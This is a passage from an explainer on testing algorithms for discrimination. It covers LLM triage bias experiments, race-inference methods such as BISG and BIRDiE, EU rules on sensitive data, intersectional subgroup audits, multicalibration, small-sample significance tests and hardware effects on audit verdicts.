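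Wang and colleagues then put five copies of the same model into a team, which debated each case for two rounds before deciding. They tried four arrangements, in which each copy read all the others, read only its neighbours in a ring, read only the previous copy in a chain, or communicated through a hub. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the teams rated the Black version as more urgent on average. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. A gap of 0.05 means moving the equivalent of one patient in 20 by one level.

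Wang and colleagues report that every model had at least one arrangement that amplified its bias, but they count an unchanged gap as amplified. With only 120 cases and such small differences, the evidence is stronger for the consistent direction of the differences than for the ranking of the arrangements.

The gap was hard to remove or detect. Removing every racial word from the material for the team's final step changed it by at most about 0.02, because the earlier answers already reflected the label. Telling the models to correct their own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a rerun where two of the models had to explain themselves, 62 of 720 pairs of decisions differed in urgency, yet none of the 1,983 explanations behind them mentioned race. A doctor who saw only one version would have had no reason to suspect that the label mattered.

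The paper's preferred remedy shows each team member the same patient with a different race. When all the members could read one another's answers, this reduced the gap between those who saw the Black version and those who saw the White version by 67% to 94%. The same comparison can't be made for the team's final decision, because there is only one. Giving every member the version without race eliminated the gap by design, with about the same accuracy.

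### Results in opposite directions

The employers in the 2004 study favoured white names, while the language models gave Black patients more urgent care. Tests of sex can show a different pattern. Wang and colleagues presented 118 cases with male and female patients and found no gap between the sexes in the final decisions. But during debates through a hub, the models' scan decisions shifted towards men in all ten cases where the gap changed. Ten shifts in the same direction would be unlikely by chance in a single planned test, but the researchers could have looked at many combinations of decision, arrangement and stage.

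Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent care can do harm. Emergency departments have limited capacity, so moving one patient forward delays another, and unnecessary tests and admissions are also harmful. More urgent care might still be a useful correction if hospitals have neglected Black patients. They also found that the models were about equally accurate for both versions, judged by the urgency level in the hospital's records, but those records would be a poor standard if staff had underestimated how ill Black patients were. Whether the shift is an error depends on the patients' actual needs, which researchers cannot learn by changing the label.

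A paired test can miss bias that a comparison of real patients would reveal. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness did not use race, so a paired test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have found no bias.

### From a changed word to real applicants

A paired test measures how a decision-maker responds to a particular signal in a particular set of cases. Real patients' files may not state race, and they can also differ in staff notes, the tests ordered and the patient's address. A strong response to the word "Black" may therefore have no effect in practice if the files omit the word, and a model that ignores the word may still respond to an address. In hiring, many Black applicants have names that employers do not associate with any race, so the gap in callbacks between résumés with the names Lakisha and Emily does not estimate the average disadvantage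 of Black applicants.

Suppose the bank in the loan example uses applicants' names, and a tester resubmits all 1,000 applications from group B with names typical of group A. If approvals rise from 44% to 47%, the names account for 3 points of the 12-point gap between the groups. The other 9 points come from differences in the rest of the applications, such as income and credit history. The test shows that the bank treats applications differently when only the name differs. Whether the remaining 9 points are fair depends on why the applications differ and which of those reasons the bank may legitimately act on, which can't be determined from this test.

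## Testing when group membership is not recorded

Many lenders, employers and websites have no group label for the people they make decisions about. US credit law generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, where another law requires it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that rules meant to ensure fairness often restrict the data needed to test for it. In the European Union, data protection law allows organisations to collect data on race, religion or sexuality only under strict conditions.

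Companies often avoid asking people for demographic data even where it is legal. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) reports that most legal and policy teams advise against collecting such data unless the law requires it. One reason is that a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may be easier to sue than one that never looked.

Some people also decline to state their group. In the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues, about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups studied. A tester can compare only the people who answered, and they may differ from those who didn't. Suppose half of each group in the loan example answers. The bank approves 56% of A whether or not they answer, but in B it approves 50% of those who answer and 38% of those who don't. The measured impact ratio is then 50/56, or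 0.89, while the true ratio is 44/56, or 0.79.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It combines two kinds of census data: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and where the members of each group live. For surname s, area g and group r,

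P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all the groups r′.

Suppose 30% of people with the invented surname Tarvell belong to group B and 70% to group A. The invented district of Eastmoor is home to 4% of all the members of B and 1% of all the members of A. For a Tarvell in Eastmoor, the calculation is:

- Group B: 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012
- Group A: 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007
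- Probability of B: 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.007) = 63%

The surname alone made A more likely, but the address reverses that.

The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, so that a member of A named Tarvell is no more likely to live in Eastmoor than any other member of A. This assumption fails if relatives live near one another. If most of Eastmoor's Tarvells come from one family in group A, the estimate of 63% is far too high. Broad group categories cause the same problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Asian Americans named Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

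Researchers often check BISG against voter files from North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. McCartan and colleagues found that the most likely race according to BISG was correct for 76% to 80% of voters, depending on how precisely they knew the address. This is only 5 to 9 percentage points better than labelling everyone White, since 71% of the voters were White.

Xin and colleagues used a version that adds first names, and it labelled 81% of 1.85 million voters correctly. But it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White. The 74% accuracy their paper gives for Black voters is actually the share of "Black" labels that were correct.

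### One label or a set of probabilities

A tester can turn these probabilities into selection rates in two ways. The simpler way is to give each person a single race. The applicant from Eastmoor then counts as a member of B, or drops out of the test if the tester accepts only labels that are at least, say, 80% certain. The alternative is to carry the probabilities forward, so that she counts as 0.63 of a person in B and 0.37 of a person in A. If p_i is applicant i's probability of belonging to B, and D_i is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the weighted selection rate for B is

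Σ p_i D_i / Σ p_i

Random errors in single labels shrink the measured gap, as in the earlier example of the loan officer. Suppose 20% of the people labelled A by the tester really belong to B, and 20% of those labelled B belong to A. If the bank approves mislabelled people at the same rate as the rest of their true group, the measured selection rates are

- labelled A: 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6%
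- labelled B: 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 56% = 46.4%

The impact ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule.

Weighting can make this worse. If each person's label has an 80% probability of being correct, the weighted rates are 52.2% for A and 47.8% for B, a ratio of 0.92. The calculation assigns 20% of the approvals among people labelled B to group A. But the bank approves members of A more often, so they actually received more than 20% of those approvals.

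### Why errors can also exaggerate a gap

In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a discrimination case against the car lender Ally, which had to pay $98 million. Critics objected that the method overstated racial gaps, and Republican staff of a congressional committee called it "junk science". *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explained how overstatement can happen even though random errors shrink a gap.

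In their example, 100 people live in a high-income neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. Another 100 live in a low-income neighbourhood, 30 from A and 70 from B. The tester knows only each applicant's neighbourhood, so giving each applicant a single group label puts everyone in the high-income neighbourhood in A and everyone in the low-income one in B. The first two lending policies below are theirs, and the third is added for contrast.

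| Approval rates, A / B | True gap | Gap with single labels | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income 100% / 100%, low-income 0% / 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| High-income 70% / 80%, low-income 20% / 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| High-income 80% / 70%, low-income 30% / 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

Single labels exaggerate the gap under all three policies because the labelling errors are related to income. The tester mislabels richer members of B as A and poorer members of A as B, and richer people are more likely to get a loan.

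Weighting gives the right answer when the bank treats neighbours alike. It overstates the gap when the bank favours B over its neighbours in A, and understates it when the bank favours A, which is the situation a discrimination test is meant to catch. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a large sample, the error in A's weighted selection rate is

−E[Cov(1{G = A}, D | Z)] / P(G = A)

where Z is the proxy, here the neighbourhood, and 1{G = A} equals 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures how strongly approval goes with belonging to A among people with the same proxy. Under the third policy it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in each neighbourhood. Dividing by A's share of the population, 0.5, gives an error of −4.2 points, so the weighted rate for A is 60.8% when the true rate is 65%.

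The errors also went in opposite directions in real data. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicants' own statements of their race, and estimated race from the census tract alone. Single labels overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a single label from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and tended to increase the overstatement.

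### Car insurance in North Carolina

Insurance regulators have begun to consider tests that use inferred race, as in Colorado's draft rules. Xin and colleagues examined the results such a test might give. They matched the North Carolina voters with the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same sex, age group and ZIP code, and calculated how much more each other group would pay than White drivers.

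| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The "mixing alone" column shows the gaps that result from assigning everyone the average premium of their true group and then sorting people by inferred race. Every gap shrinks because many White drivers are misclassified into the other groups. But with the actual premiums, the gap for Black drivers is 29% larger than it should be.

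The likely reason is geography. The method tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, so it is more likely to miss Black drivers in mostly White areas. Those it labels Black live disproportionately in ZIP codes with many Black residents, where premiums also differ. After adjusting for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black drivers was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

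These premiums are area averages rather than what the voters paid, and they vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. The inferred labels also use ZIP codes, so the study is close to a worst case for single labels. Chen and colleagues' result implies that weighting should be much more accurate on such data, because race makes no difference to the premium once ZIP code, age and sex are known. A real insurer's prices would also reflect credit and driving records, and the errors could then be in either direction.

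### Ranges in place of single estimates

A more cautious tester can report every gap consistent with the data. Under the second lending policy above, for example, the bank approves 73 people in the high-income neighbourhood and 27 in the low-income one. The tester knows the racial make-up of each neighbourhood but not who got the loans.

In the high-income neighbourhood, B received between 3 and 30 of the 73 approvals. The minimum is 3 because only 70 members of A live there. In the low-income neighbourhood, B received between 0 and 27 approvals. In total, B received between 3 and 57 of the 100 approvals, so the gap could be anywhere from 94 points in A's favour to 14 points in B's.

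*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) shows that the data generally can't determine a single value for common fairness measures when the tester has only proxies for group membership. It gives procedures for finding the narrowest range of values that the data support for several fairness criteria, including gaps in true positive rates.

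Better proxies narrow the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% A or 95% B and the approvals stayed the same, the gap would lie between 36 and 56 points. Under the first policy, where everyone in one neighbourhood gets a loan and nobody in the other does, the range shrinks to a single value, 40 points. A wide range may do little to help a regulator decide whether to bring a case, but a single estimate from the same data would be precise only because of an assumption the tester cannot check.

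### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), uses BISG probabilities to produce a single estimate. It assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race at the same address, whereas weighting is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address.

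Each surname then supplies an equation. Suppose that in one district, 90% of people with one surname belong to B, and the bank approves 45.2% of them. Of those with another surname, 20% belong to B, and the bank approves 53.6%. If a and b are the approval rates for A and B in that district,

- 0.1a + 0.9b = 45.2%
- 0.8a + 0.2b = 53.6%

The solution is a = 56% and b = 44%. With thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, real data give far more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can produce impossible results, such as a negative approval rate, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%.

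McCartan and colleagues tested the method on a million North Carolina voters, comparing the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race (true gap) | 54.6 points |
| Weighting | 24.1 points |
| Single labels | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 points |

BIRDiE's assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to names, as when an employer rejects applicants with Black-sounding surnames. Weighting may be better in that case, if the estimates of race use everything the employer saw. The assumption can also fail when surnames reveal differences within a group, such as between immigrants from different Asian countries. To check, a tester can sort surnames by likely national origin and see whether the result changes.

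All these methods depend on good probabilities. Standard BISG needs a table showing how common each surname is in each racial group, which many countries do not publish. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces that table with lists of names associated with each group. It performed as well as the standard method on voters in Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also applies it to religious sects in Lebanon.

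### Measuring fairness without seeing anyone's race

Estimating race creates a sensitive record about each person, even if the estimate is wrong. LinkedIn has built a system that tries to avoid keeping such records. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race. The company first tried to correct statistically for the difference between these members and the rest, which gave the right direction of bias but not a reliable estimate of its size.

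In the system it now uses, a testing team handles the data on race and a separate product team holds the model's scores and outcomes.

1. The testing team randomly changes some of the self-reported answers, so that no record reliably reveals what a member said. It combines them with BISG probabilities and lowers any that are close to certainty.
2. Both teams encrypt their members' identifiers in a way that lets them match records without seeing each other's lists.
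3. The product team encrypts its scores and outcomes. The testing team calculates weighted totals from the encrypted numbers without being able to read them.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data on individual members.

The random changes follow a rule from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what anyone can learn about one person. With six racial categories, the system keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5) and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate data. If ε is 2, for example, about 60% of the answers stay the same.

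LinkedIn uses the system to test how its AI ranks people and content. Encryption protects members' privacy but does not correct errors in BISG. The system also relies on weighting, so it can understate a gap for the reasons Chen and colleagues identified. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so members have to trust the company to follow its own rules. Airbnb's similar project used an outside partner.

### Whether to collect the data

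When estimates of group membership are poor, researchers can ask people which groups they belong to. Andrus and Villeneuve do not always oppose this, but they argue that researchers too often treat missing data as a technical obstacle and overlook the risks to the people whose data is recorded.

A list of people's race or sexuality can help someone discriminate against them, and governments increasingly request data from companies. Removing names offers limited protection, because people may still be identifiable from the remaining details. Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 officials began using it to decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

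Collecting demographic data also poses risks to whole groups. It can add to the surveillance that disadvantaged communities already face, and people may respond by withholding information. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. The institution that collects the data also usually decides which categories to use and what counts as unfair, so the people affected have little say. Andrus and Villeneuve want affected communities involved in these decisions, and note that interviews and small studies can reveal unequal treatment without a large database.

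Not recording group membership can also cause harm, largely to the same communities. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities left race out of their records, which hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino people. Without group labels, companies often release a system, learn of discrimination from individual complaints, and only then repair it. Interviews can show that a company treated some people badly, but they rarely reveal a 12-point gap in approval rates between groups.

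A company that doesn't ask people their race can still infer it from names and addresses without telling anyone, and those people cannot decline or correct the inference. A voluntary question with a stated purpose is easier to defend on privacy grounds, but many people will not answer it, perhaps especially those with the most reason to fear misuse. Some researchers and officials therefore favour having a trusted third party hold the group labels and run the tests, so that the bank or insurer never sees the labels.

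### What European law now allows

The EU's AI Act originally let developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use sensitive data to look for bias. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Article 4a covers what EU law calls special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex.

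Developers of high-risk systems may now use such data "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions, on top of ordinary data protection law:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
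3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias they test for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. An example in the regulation's preamble is a scoring tool for public permits or licences that could exclude some groups from public services.

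The extension creates no duty to test. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 4a already applies so that developers can prepare.

Some of the safeguards may make testing harder. The fourth condition appears to bar organisations from giving the labels to an independent auditor or other trusted third party. The fifth requires an organisation that corrects a gap to delete the data it would need to check later whether the gap has returned. Permission to use the data also does not ensure that the data exist. An employer in the EU may now be allowed to test its hiring software for ethnic bias, but applicants can still choose not to state their ethnicity.

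## Overlapping groups and small samples

Even with a reliable label for everyone, a tester has to decide whether to compare one attribute at a time or to combine them. Suppose a bank has 2,000 applicants and approves them as follows:

| | Men | Women | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% |
| Group B | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

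The bank refuses every man in A and every woman in B, yet its approval rates are the same for A and B, and for men and women. If half the people in each of the four subgroups would repay, the bank also satisfies equalized odds for each attribute. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give this example for race and sex in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

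Such exact cancellation is contrived, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often satisfied a fairness criterion for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

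Courts have faced the same problem. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though none of them was Black. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) takes the case from Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way disadvantages can compound for people in several groups.

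### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured such a gap in three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen to balance sex and skin tone. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, and gender labels came from names, titles and appearance. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

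Older test sets could hide this problem. In one US government benchmark, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A system that misclassified 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of 2.3% there. On the new photographs, 21.3% of which showed darker-skinned women, the rate would be 8%.

These errors did not cancel out as the bank's decisions did, so a test by sex alone would have found a problem but understated it. Nearly half the women in the photographs had darker skin, so an error rate of 34.7% among them could appear as 17% among women overall.

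These figures are for products from more than eight years ago. Scheuerman and colleagues later reported results for photos tagged #woman, but they did not separate women by skin tone, so their results cannot show whether the gap has closed.

### Searching a large family of subgroups

Kearns and colleagues propose testing every subgroup in a large family, such as all combinations of the protected attributes. A classifier passes if, for every subgroup g in the family,

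P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. In the four-cell example, each cell scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A similar formula compares false positive rates among people whose outcome is negative.

The auditor needs people's protected attributes and the decisions about them, but not the other features the bank used. To audit error rates, the auditor also needs the actual outcomes. The auditor either passes the classifier or identifies a subgroup for which it violates the criterion. Checking every subgroup separately soon becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows, since 20 yes-or-no attributes give more than a million combinations.

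A faster method is to train a second model to predict the bank's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the four-cell example, the rule "approve women in A, refuse everyone else" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so it identifies the women in A as a group with an unusual selection rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is essentially as hard as this kind of prediction. No efficient method is guaranteed to work in every case, even for simple families of subgroups. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, but a violation may still exist if they find nothing.

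The data needed grows much more slowly than the number of subgroups. Going from 10 yes-or-no attributes to 20 multiplies the number of combinations by 1,024 but only roughly doubles the data required. The formula gives small subgroups little weight, so the auditor does not need precise estimates of their selection rates. But this weighting also gives small subgroups little protection. If the bank approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, that group scores 0.005, the same as a one-percentage-point gap for a group that makes up half the applicants.

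The family of subgroups also needs limits. If any set of people counted as a subgroup, an auditor could group together everyone the classifier got wrong and call the classifier unfair to that group, so every imperfect classifier would fail.

Kearns and colleagues also use the audit to train fairer classifiers. An Auditor algorithm repeatedly finds the worst violation, and a Learner algorithm adjusts the classifier in response. This produces a random mixture of classifiers. On crime data with 18 protected attributes, they approximately equalized false positive rates across a large family of subgroups while keeping the predictions useful.

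### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extends calibration to a large family of groups. A score is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group in the family, people with score v have an average chance of the positive outcome within α of v. The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group. The family might contain every group that four attributes can describe, and the attributes need not include race or sex.

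The method needs a sample of people with their features and outcomes, and works as follows:

1. Start with any set of scores.
2. Find a group in the family, and a score within it, where the outcome rate differs from the score by more than α.
3. Correct those people's scores.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Each correction makes the scores more accurate, so the process eventually stops. Searching the same records repeatedly could lead the method to correct for chance patterns, so it limits how much the answer to each query reveals about any one record.

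Multicalibration would expose the bank that scored everyone by postcode and ignored income. If the family of groups includes southern applicants whose income indicates that they are likely to repay, the method raises their scores from 0.3 to about 0.9 and lowers the other southern scores to about 0.15.

The theoretical guarantee can require a great deal of data. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups only doubles the sample size. But the sample size is also proportional to 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45, and at a tolerance of 0.01 this factor alone is 100 billion. The sample size grows further if the family includes smaller groups. These are worst-case figures, and real problems may need far less data. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups unless the family has a structure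 that makes it easier to search.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that any predictor can be converted into a multicalibrated one whose average squared error is at most 6α higher. This guarantees a small loss of accuracy only when α is small. At α = 0.05, the bound allows an increase of up to 0.3, which is more than the total error from giving everyone a score of 0.5 (at most 0.25).

The method cannot correct wrong outcomes in the data or identify good borrowers if no recorded feature distinguishes them. It also does not equalize error rates. Tay-Sachs disease is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would accept more false positives in that group. But they also want the model to distinguish among Ashkenazi patients instead of relying on ancestry alone.

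### When two ways of dividing people conflict

Stewart shows that satisfying a criterion for one way of dividing people can rule it out for another. The point can be made with three loan applicants:

| Applicant | Group | Sex | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Man | Yes |
| 2 | A | Man | No |
| 3 | A | Woman | Yes |

A score that gives the woman 1 and both men 0.5 is calibrated by sex. One that gives the applicant in B 1 and both applicants in A 0.5 is calibrated by group. To be calibrated both ways, a score must give applicants 1 and 3 a 1 and applicant 2 a 0, which means it must predict every outcome perfectly.

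This conflict depends on very small cells. If at least one combination of group and sex contains both repayers and defaulters, the bank can give everyone the repayment rate of their own combination as a score. These scores are imperfect but calibrated by group, by sex and by combination.

A score that is calibrated for every possible group must predict every outcome perfectly, because a group can be a single person, who either repays a loan or does not. Allowing a tolerance helps little, because each person's score must still be within that tolerance of the actual outcome. Equalized odds for every possible group would require the same score for everyone with the same outcome.

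The result concerns actual outcomes, whereas Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define calibration by each person's probability of an outcome. If someone has a 70% chance of repaying, a score of 0.7 is accurate under that definition, even in a group of one. Part of what Stewart calls bias is therefore luck, which averages out in large groups.

Stewart also gives a reason to test combinations directly. If calibration or equalized odds holds exactly for every combination of race and sex, it also holds for race and sex separately. The four-cell example shows that the reverse is not always true.

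### What a score means for one person

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing whatever a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8, and the scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex.

| Group with a score of 8 | Chance of the outcome |
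|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Calibration by race does not settle which of these figures applies to Emily, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest group does not solve it, because someone could always add another fact about her, and the group would eventually be too small to provide reliable data. Multicalibration checks more groups, but some remain miscalibrated unless the predictions are perfect. A judge who knew the right group for each person could look up the chance directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

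One reply is that calibration concerns only averages, so a score of 8 means the same on average for white and Black people. Hu accepts this but thinks it is little comfort to Emily, whose own chance may be quite different from the average.

Hu's argument shows that calibration by race does not determine what each person's score means. Miscalibration can still be harmful, as when COMPAS scores overstate women's risk. Hu leaves open the possibility that calibration could serve as a diagnostic.

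### Who decides which groups count

The court in the General Motors case feared that recognising combinations of protected characteristics would open a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes. Stewart thinks no list of groups can be fixed in advance, because the groups that matter depend on the decision and on social conditions. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of people who wear size 8 shoes, who would share a grievance if those shoes became scarce.

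The philosopher Benjamin Eva would choose the groups beforehand, based on their history and their social and political importance, and would let errors within them offset one another. In his example, a risk score treats older drivers too harshly at one level and too leniently at another. Hu answers that a driver who gets an unfairly high score gains nothing when another older driver gets an unfairly low one.

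Searching the data can reveal harm to groups that nobody had thought to test. But people still have to choose which attributes to search and how to combine them, and to judge whether any gap the search finds matters morally.

### Small cells and many tests

Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which make 36 subgroups. With 7,214 people, the average subgroup has 200. But Black and white defendants account for 6,150 people, leaving 1,064 for the other 24 subgroups, or about 44 each. If a developer reserves a third of the data for testing, the test set will have only about 15 people from each of those 24.

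Real gaps can fail to reach significance in small groups, as the 12-point gap in the loan example did with 50 applicants per group. Running many tests can also produce false alarms. The COMPAS categories define 83 groups, counting single attributes, pairs and full combinations. If a system treated all of them alike, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about four false alarms on average. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real gaps easier to miss. For 36 comparisons, it raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.2, so the 12-point gap would need about 355 people per group to be significant, instead of 134.

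*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to the size of the group. It uses a standard large-sample test if there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates on the data, and simulates thousands of possible values for the gap. If the central 95% of these values excludes zero, the method reports a violation.

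They also calculate how many refusals would be enough to show that a group is at a disadvantage:

| Refused in the whole population | Group size | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

When 90% of people are refused overall, a group of fewer than 35 cannot show a statistically significant disadvantage even if every member is refused. A competitive hiring process could therefore reject every member of a small group and still pass the test.

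Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points, using COMPAS and census income data split at random 20 times. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed threshold indicated a violation in about half the splits, while their method never did. For a large census group, the fixed threshold missed a gap that their method detected. Both failures are central to Ferrara's 2026 thesis, which includes this work.

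The method tests each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups, so false alarms become more likely as more groups are tested. Like any significance test, it can also flag a trivial gap in a large group or miss a real one in a small group.

An auditor who can query the system directly may make better use of limited data. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that chooses the most informative queries for comparing groups, without reconstructing the whole model. One version tolerates some false answers from a company trying to hide a gap. However, the method compares separate groups defined by one attribute, not overlapping ones.

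### Running the same model on different hardware

An audit's result can also depend on how a computer does the arithmetic. Different chips and settings round numbers differently, which can move a score near the cutoff to the other side. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measured this effect using public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. The study kept the trained model, records, cutoff and audit code the same and varied how the computer ran the model.

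With strict 32-bit arithmetic, none of a small language model's 204,204 decisions changed on three processors. A common faster setting changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, with about 22 in common, so which people were affected depended partly on the hardware. In the planned tests, changing only the arithmetic did not change any audit verdict. When the researchers weighted the data to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above their tolerance of 0.05.

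Settings that compress a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. With 8-bit numbers, a larger language model selected 54% of people instead of 45% in the employment test, and its results by sex changed from fail to pass:

| Gap between men and women | Strict arithmetic | 8-bit | 8-bit, same number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 5.7 points | 4.2 points | 5.4 points |
| Error rates | 5.2 points | 3.9 points | 4.8 points |

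The last column shows that much of the improvement came from selecting more people. When the same number of people were selected, the remaining changes were small enough to be due to chance, so the study does not show that 8-bit arithmetic is fairer.

No setting changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule. At the planned cutoffs, the samples were too small to settle any of the pass-or-fail verdicts that did change. Sampling error was therefore usually a greater concern than the choice of setting. But Zhang and Chu compared groups by one attribute at a time and excluded groups with fewer than 100 test records. Smaller groups defined by several attributes would probably be more sensitive to the settings, because a single changed decision moves their rates further.

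Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors choose the groups, tests and computer settings before seeing any scores. They should then run the model at least twice under each setting and report the range of results separately from the sampling error. The auditor should make these choices because a company could pick the settings under which its model passes.
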